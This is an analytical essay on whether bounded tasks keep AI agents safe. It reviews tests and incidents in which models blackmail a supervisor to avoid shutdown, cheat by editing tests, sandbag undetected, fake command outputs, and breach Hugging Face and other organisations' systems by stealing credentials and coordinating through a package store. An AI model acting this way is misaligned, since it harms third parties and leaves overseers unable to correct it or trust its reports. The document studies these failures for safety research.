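Anthropic's 2025 tests of what it calls agentic misalignment produced more alarming behaviour. In the best-known test, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

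In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to act harmfully when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. The behaviour included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed it to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, and knew of no such case in real use at the time.

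The most important test conditions for bounded tasks are those where the model had no assigned goal to protect. Even then, some models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement, which a drive to finish the job can't explain. Training may have given these models some preference for their own survival. If so, they would have that preference in any job, and making the job smaller wouldn't limit it.

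The best rival explanation is that the models were completing a story. An inbox that contains a deadline, a secret and little else points fairly clearly to blackmail, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may continue the plot. The model in the DeepMind quiz also faced the threat of replacement and didn't resist, but its instructions explicitly required it to comply, so the two results don't contradict each other. The blackmail scenario is also weaker evidence about tasks that finish, because looking after a company's email has no end point.

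### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took ordinary programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the automated tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a function that should return 2 according to the description might have to return 3 to pass the test. They instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating.

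GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in realistic projects with many files and one altered test, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. When Zhong and colleagues added a second test that contradicted the first, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in realistic projects, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%.

Unclear instructions explain much of the cheating on short problems. When the prompt asked for a function that met the description and passed all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems whose tests contradicted the description. With the strict wording, it cheated on 1%. Unclear instructions explain much less of the cheating on realistic projects, where the strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

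Letting agents stop at once and flag a task for a person helped more. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on realistic projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the break-even calculation, an impossible test sets the chance of honest success to zero, so even a poor shortcut looks better than carrying on. Being able to stop and report gives the agent another way to finish. By contrast, when agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%, while their honest pass rate on the unaltered tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

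Restricting the agents' access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests cut it almost to zero but made the agents worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only access restored most of that performance but stopped only the cheats that relied on editing the tests. AI monitors that read the agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on realistic projects.

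These rates show what a model does when it can produce the expected result only by cheating. They don't apply to everyday work, where most bugs have a legitimate fix.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

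| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it may have been able to do honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a skill other than the one being tested. Discarding the attempts removes the results for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon.

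METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because a model that misbehaves openly is easier to catch. It would be more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

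### An attack outside the exercise

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulations of a difficult cybersecurity exercise. The assigned task had a clear end point, but earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it, so no real systems or people were involved.

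Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also used fake identities to deceive the simulated developers. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, so the figures reflect what the model was inclined and able to do, not what a customer would see.

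Unclear scope was part of the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, reports an earlier round of results. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left open whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

But in a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning addressed scope every time. It often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. This makes it hard to blame the instructions for what Astra did.

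AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that Astra often suspected its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out the errors that revealed this. If Astra attacks only when it is right about being in a simulation, the test shows little about how it would behave on real networks. However, other developers' models have wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their assigned scope. A model that attacks systems it believes are simulated is therefore safe only if it never makes this mistake.

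OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the same problem and to doubts that existing safeguards would be enough for future models. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in September, said OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither account allows a comparison of GPT-6.1 with Astra.

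### Did the newer model get better or worse?

AISI's figures suggest that OpenAI's models leave their scope more often as they become more capable, but most of the other tests of the same two models suggest the opposite.

| What the tester counted | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for another way after a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
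| Attacking a planted target during a nearly impossible exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Ability could explain a good deal of the conflict. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a model completes one only if it both tries and succeeds:

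share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97% (invented numbers), they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs. Those rates are close to what AISI found, even though the two models in this example are equally inclined to attack. AISI also saw Astra carry out more of the individual steps, such as creating fake accounts, so Astra may also be more inclined to attack than Sol, though those steps take some skill too.

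The models do differ in ability. In December, AISI reported on a simulated company network it had built to resist attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The task was bounded because the goal was to recover one administrator's credential, and the models were authorised to attack the network. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

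AISI had again disabled the safeguards. No human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The exercise helps estimate *p* in the break-even calculation, the chance that an attempt to seize a company's network would succeed. It doesn't show whether models would be inclined to try, since these models were doing what they were told. At least on this network, *p* has risen quickly, which increases the risk wherever safety depends on models not wanting to try.

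Sol and Astra also differ in their training. OpenAI taught Astra how its rules apply in a wide variety of realistic situations and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. Because Astra is also more capable, comparing it with Sol can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of training.

OpenAI ran its office tests on three models from one generation, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, listed here in rising order of their scores on a medical benchmark in the same document. Their rates of unintended outcomes were 19.7%, 13.5% and 18.8%, which show no steady trend with capability. The rate then dropped to 3.4% with Astra. This is only one set of tests, and the three models may also differ in training, but the results fit the idea that training affects these rates more than capability does.

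*ImpossibleBench* gives similarly mixed evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on realistic projects. Yet the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less. This difference between the two companies' models suggests that capability alone does not determine cheating.

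OpenAI's tests are also limited evidence of whether agents stay within scope in general. OpenAI developed the planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI-sharing platform, and the test covers only two planted services. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to match that test, and it built the tests with the warnings and the automated reviewer after Astra's training had ended. Astra may still have learned to avoid the kinds of violation OpenAI already knew about, while AISI's simulation gave it a less familiar opportunity to exceed its scope. But AISI also built its simulation from past incidents, and it considers spotting new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem.

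The most realistic comparison used 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. OpenAI replayed each task up to its final stage, let each model finish it, and had an automated monitor flag serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73 flags, and Astra received 34 (0.063% of tasks). In one case, Astra was asked to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, but less often for most other kinds of misbehaviour.

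Even a rate of 0.063% would mean about 190 seriously objectionable actions a day across 300,000 daily tasks. Explicit rules about when to consult the user reduce unintended outcomes, but by less for a model that is already careful. In the office tests, such rules cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### Are the failures plans or accidents?

Two agents can fail equally often and be dangerous in different ways. An agent that deletes the failing test every time is consistently pursuing the wrong thing. Another might delete the test once, edit the wrong file the next time and then leave a patch half written. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of the inconsistent kind. They had models attempt each question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

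error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. The pattern remained when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so it did not arise only because harder questions take longer.

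Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of several sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models apparently learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

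Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. In an invented example, a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although both bias and variance have fallen.

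Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex work to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, power-seeking is less of a concern, because it takes a long sequence of consistent steps. Such accidents would still be a problem for anyone who relies on repetition to catch mistakes, because some actions can't be undone. Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance, but running ten agents on a live database doesn't help if one of them deletes it.

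Hägele and colleagues' result may not extend to the cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, however. They believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve. One example is an agent that has learned to value passing tests over working software, and GPT-5's 76% cheating rate looks more like a consistent preference than noise.

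A model can also behave inconsistently between runs and still follow a sustained plan within one. Astra completed an attack in fewer than a third of AISI's simulations, but in some simulations it made harmless contributions to a software project to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* were also much weaker than Astra, and there is no comparable measurement here for models of its ability.

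### Models that recognise the test

Low rates of misbehavior in tests are reassuring only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But 41% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, and 51% at the maximum, included reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often mentioned being tested and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

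A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects a grade, or carelessly because it thinks nothing is real, as AISI feared with its simulated attacks. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from Astra behaving better in tasks it openly recognised as tests.

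But this correction accounts only for what a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra does this unprompted. Still, METR's worry about Sol applies more strongly to Astra, because a model that recognises more tests and reveals less of its reasoning would produce lower rates even if it were no more inclined to stay within its task.

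## What happened when agents went beyond their tasks on real systems?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and broke into servers that did not belong to OpenAI. Each agent had a small task with a clear end point. The attack is the best-documented case of its kind because OpenAI published a technical report and outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

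### The task and its limits

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a short piece of data that proves it got in, and then its job is over.

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote the outside account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, though they could fetch software from an internal package store. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full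 ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the exercises had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended flaw is useless in 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, or 22% of the set. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved exercise was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

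### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its exercise was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same package store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

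The agents soon found a way to produce the correct flag for any exercise without attacking anything. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second check of their work records would disqualify them. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked, disguise their records or swap their targets for easier ones.

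The agents kept working because they doubted that they had succeeded. Their doubt was reasonable. A commenter on the report's forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, says that ExploitGym's public code penalises flags obtained by an unintended route.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Other agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scoring worked. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to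 having administrator access in several parts of the system.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI first said publicly in July that the models had been looking for the exercises' solutions. By late August the explanation had changed. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes the models as having already cheated successfully and trying to hide it from a check that would never take place.

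Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

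The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, though the investigators had little time to check the classifications. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so the two August reports don't fully agree. In both accounts, the agents wanted something that would help with the exercises. Two-thirds also wanted credentials or infrastructure, the kind of instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, even though their assigned job was to retrieve one piece of data.

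Some agents put other agents' success ahead of their own. Agents with little computing budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise, so that the others could learn from the results. One hesitated until another agent told it that the information could "save hundreds". An agent that cared only about its own flag would have had no reason to agree unless it thought it had already lost its chance of getting it, as several of these agents did. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate from training in which models worked together through an official tool.

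At least one agent decided that more effort wasn't worth the risk. It had set up an experiment to run when it submitted its answer, but it was already more than 90% confident that its flag would pass. It estimated that the experiment might help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its result in more than 20%, so it deleted the experiment and submitted. This is the same comparison as in the break-even calculation.

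### They knew it was out of scope

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was not part of their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found no agents that believed the attack was an intended part of the exercise, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

In rare cases, scruples changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked account, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. Across about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

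Agents also falsified records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained faked command outputs, which the investigators describe as small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the faked outputs the investigators found in transcripts from OpenAI.

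### How it ended

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

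OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in training had been leaving one another notes in the package store since May. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, and the staff decided that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, heavy agent activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new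 message board a day later.

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. Five days later it halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and expanded automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

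### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems. In each, the task was a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle that ends when the agent finds a hidden piece of data. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident was in April.

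Claude seems to have mistaken the real systems it came across for legitimate parts of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. If so, these agents made a different kind of error from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This matters for delegation because better information would help an agent that mistakes a company's server for a practice target, but different motives or stronger barriers are needed for one that knowingly attacks a real server.

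Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. According to the OECD's summary, the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training and tighter security.

The table also includes a much smaller case than these breaches, which OpenAI found when it looked back through its training records. OpenAI had asked an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there.

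| | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's three breaches | Practice social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Retrieve a flag through one specified flaw | Find hidden data in a security exercise | Publish a post whose update time reads as specified |
| Was the limit clear to the agent? | Yes, and agents often acknowledged it | Apparently not, since Claude took real systems for part of the exercise | The request, as quoted, set no limit on methods |
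| Was the limit enforced? | Partly; agents broke through the isolation | No; the environments were misconfigured | No; the agent could gain full control |
| What agents did | Attacked another company to learn about the scorer | Entered three organisations' live systems | Took over their machine to change the time |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, code and private data | Unauthorised access | None outside the training environment, but training rewarded the method |

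AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs in which agents had live internet access. OpenAI reported in July that a model had posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against its instructions.

### Why did they overstep?

The simplest explanation is that the test environments were faulty, and that may be nearly enough to explain Anthropic's breaches. Faults also gave OpenAI's agents an opportunity, because the package store let them communicate and reach the internet. But those agents had to defeat several barriers on the way, and the weakness of a barrier doesn't explain why an agent would try to get past it.

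Impossible exercises explain much more. An agent can stop once it has the flag, but if there is no legitimate way to get the flag, the exercise works like an open-ended goal, because there is always something else to try. Many of the exercises therefore weren't tasks in Arbital's sense, even though their instructions looked bounded. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board as their exercises got harder and as they spent more effort on reasoning. It had given some of them far more compute than its products allow. Zhong and colleagues found that cheating fell sharply when agents could stop and report an impossible test, so a similar option might have helped here.

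Confusion about authority also contributed. Agents treated the message board as if it could give permission, assigning one another work, calling votes and obeying vetoes. But one agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, so the confusion was more about whether other agents could override the rule than about what the rule was.

The agents' persistence probably came largely from training. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. During part of one training run behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their limits increasingly often. This fits the idea that rewarding agents for completing tasks led them to use any available route. But the increase is a correlation within one run, and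 other things about the model were changing at the same time.

Nearly everything the agents tried to learn or take was connected with passing ExploitGym, which counts against the remaining possibility, that they had aims that would outlast their exercises. Some did care about more than their own result, as the self-sacrifice and the notes they left for successors show. The agent that coordinated much of the early work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no link to the exercise machines, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

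Experiments could separate these explanations:

- If impossible exercises are the main cause, the same model should rarely overstep on a set that contains only solvable ones.
- If the cause is unclear authority, a plain statement that other agents can't extend the scope should stop most of it.
- If training is responsible, versions of the model saved early in training should overstep less than later ones on identical exercises.
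- To look for lasting aims, researchers could tell agents that they had passed, leave their access in place and see whether they carried on.

OpenAI ran a test close to the second experiment when it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers use. In preliminary tests, the tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that an agent's surroundings matter, but the new setup changed several things at once. Google DeepMind's shutdown quiz is the closest test to the fourth experiment. Models in the quiz complied every time once they had handed in their answers, but they were different models and the stakes were much lower. Nobody can currently run any of these tests on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and cut off its own researchers' access.

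The breach therefore shows that an agent can pursue a bounded task by means that have no natural limit. It is much weaker evidence that agents have goals beyond the task, and very little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. These agents were skilled at breaking into computers, but they planned around a check that OpenAI hadn't installed and recorded their misconduct in readable text. A far more capable agent might have seen that the flag alone was enough, in which case it would have cheated quietly without attacking Hugging Face. It might also have carried out the same attack without leaving a trail.

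### How often does this happen?

Companies investigate and publish the runs that go wrong, so a list of incidents can't show how often agents stay within their tasks. Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs, 141,006. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's analysis, counts six affected runs among them, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure is about one run in 12. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic counted only intrusions into real organisations and AISI counted any unsanctioned action by agents that were already online.

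The Hugging Face figures can make agents seem either more or less prone to joining the attack than they were. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But most of the others may never have found the board, and nearly all the agents already using it when the attack began joined in. The low overall rate of participation may reflect a lack of opportunity more than restraint.

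Published accounts can also leave things out. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to seven questions and mostly to one week, which excluded the later attack on its own systems and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found that its analysis was error-prone and too readily reflected the attackers' point of view. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any other removals important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum page argues that nobody should call such an inquiry independent when further access depends on the company's goodwill.

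METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log all incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst. To show how often incidents occur, the companies would also have to publish how many comparable runs ended without one.

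## Can bounded tasks do the work for which open-ended AI is wanted?

The agents in these incidents had narrow exercises, but people hope to use AI for much larger tasks, such as finding new medicines or running companies with fewer staff. Several researchers have proposed ways to get such results from limited systems. Each proposal depends on a gap between what makes an AI useful and what makes it dangerous, but the researchers disagree about where that gap lies and how long it will last.

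### Many services and no single agent

A company could buy translations, software and a marketing plan from AI services without any of them having the company's success as a goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies this idea to advanced AI as a whole, describing it as a growing collection of services that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. One of the services develops new services on request. The collection could therefore come to do nearly anything people ask for, even if no system in it had a broad goal.

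One of Drexler's examples is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a lot about the world, but seeking money or its own survival would only slow the translation down. Drexler bases this on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. He points out that the thesis, which people usually cite to warn that a brilliant AI could have terrible goals, equally allows it to have small ones.

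Drexler also argues that optimising a system more strongly for a task tends to make it use fewer resources and keep more closely to the task. An engineer who tunes a translation service for speed and price, for example, makes wasted effort count against it. The claim isn't true of the broom, which loses nothing by pouring another bucket. It is plausible for products on a tight budget, but much less so for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had trained most of them to be highly persistent.

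Someone still has to decide what the company should do next, and Drexler expects people to keep that job. Competition may push them to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI in markets or on battlefields. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave time to evaluate advice, so he sees little incentive to hand those over. He doesn't claim that the result would be safe overall, because organisations that use the services could pursue power as eagerly as ever, and the services could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build.

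AI companies mostly sell general models rather than building separate systems of this kind. The same model may translate a letter for one customer and search for security flaws for another.

### One decisive task

Yudkowsky's plan for task-based AI requires only one enormous task. A careful developer would use a limited AI to stop anyone else from building an uncontrolled superintelligence, giving humanity time to solve the remaining problems. People in the field call this a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's deliberately rough example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that run advanced AI. The task is bounded because it ends when the chips are gone, and the AI wouldn't need to understand everything people value.

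The main objection is that a task large enough to matter requires dangerous capabilities. An AI that could destroy every GPU would have to defeat the security of companies and governments that wanted to keep theirs. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2022 that nobody had named an act weak enough for a safe AI to carry out and powerful enough to prevent the disaster.

The break-even calculation is a further reason for doubt, because an AI with a very hard task has much to gain from seeking power, and here the assigned task is already to overpower other people. One solution would be an AI that reasons brilliantly about a single technical field but poorly about people, politics and its own situation. However, researchers don't know how to build the technical ability without also building the ability to reason about those other subjects.

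### Strong in one field, weak in the rest

Bounded AI, an idea researchers proposed in 2025, applies this kind of unevenness to ordinary work. The aim is a system capable enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence, but without the abilities that would together let it cause a catastrophe people couldn't stop. A system could meet both conditions by being far better than any person in one field and weak in the others it would need to take control.

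AI systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so developers can limit whichever of these a job needs least. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is already superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it can't act on its own or do anything else. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but has little intelligence and only one use. Even a car that drove better than any human would pose almost no risk of taking over, because it could only drive.

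Developers can restrict an agent's autonomy by confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with few ways to affect anything outside. They can restrict generality by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data or by training a model to forget them, and intelligence by using a weaker model. Training a model to forget is the least dependable of these methods, because people can often restore the lost ability with a little further training. It also prevents legitimate uses of the same knowledge.

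The zone may be large in some fields and almost nonexistent in others. Knowing how proteins fold doesn't help an AI deceive its operators. But an agent that can find and repair an obscure flaw in a program can probably also exploit it, and the models that took control of AISI's simulated network were general models that companies also use for coding. Adding tools can also move a system out of the zone. A model that is harmless by itself may become harmful with internet access and a team of helper agents.

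Bounded AI also excludes AI safety research as a whole, which several other strategies depend on AI to do. Nobody understands the field well enough to say which results would be safe to act on. Only the parts that people can reliably check would qualify.

### An AI that only estimates probabilities

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions a system can take, goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

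They discuss narrow agents, which have goals but know and do little outside one specialised job, such as driving a car or operating a robot in a drug laboratory. Several narrow agents might still collude. Their main proposal is Scientist AI, which could be extremely intelligent but would have no goals.

Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then estimates the probability that *Y* is the right answer to question *X* by averaging over the theories:

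P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, theory)

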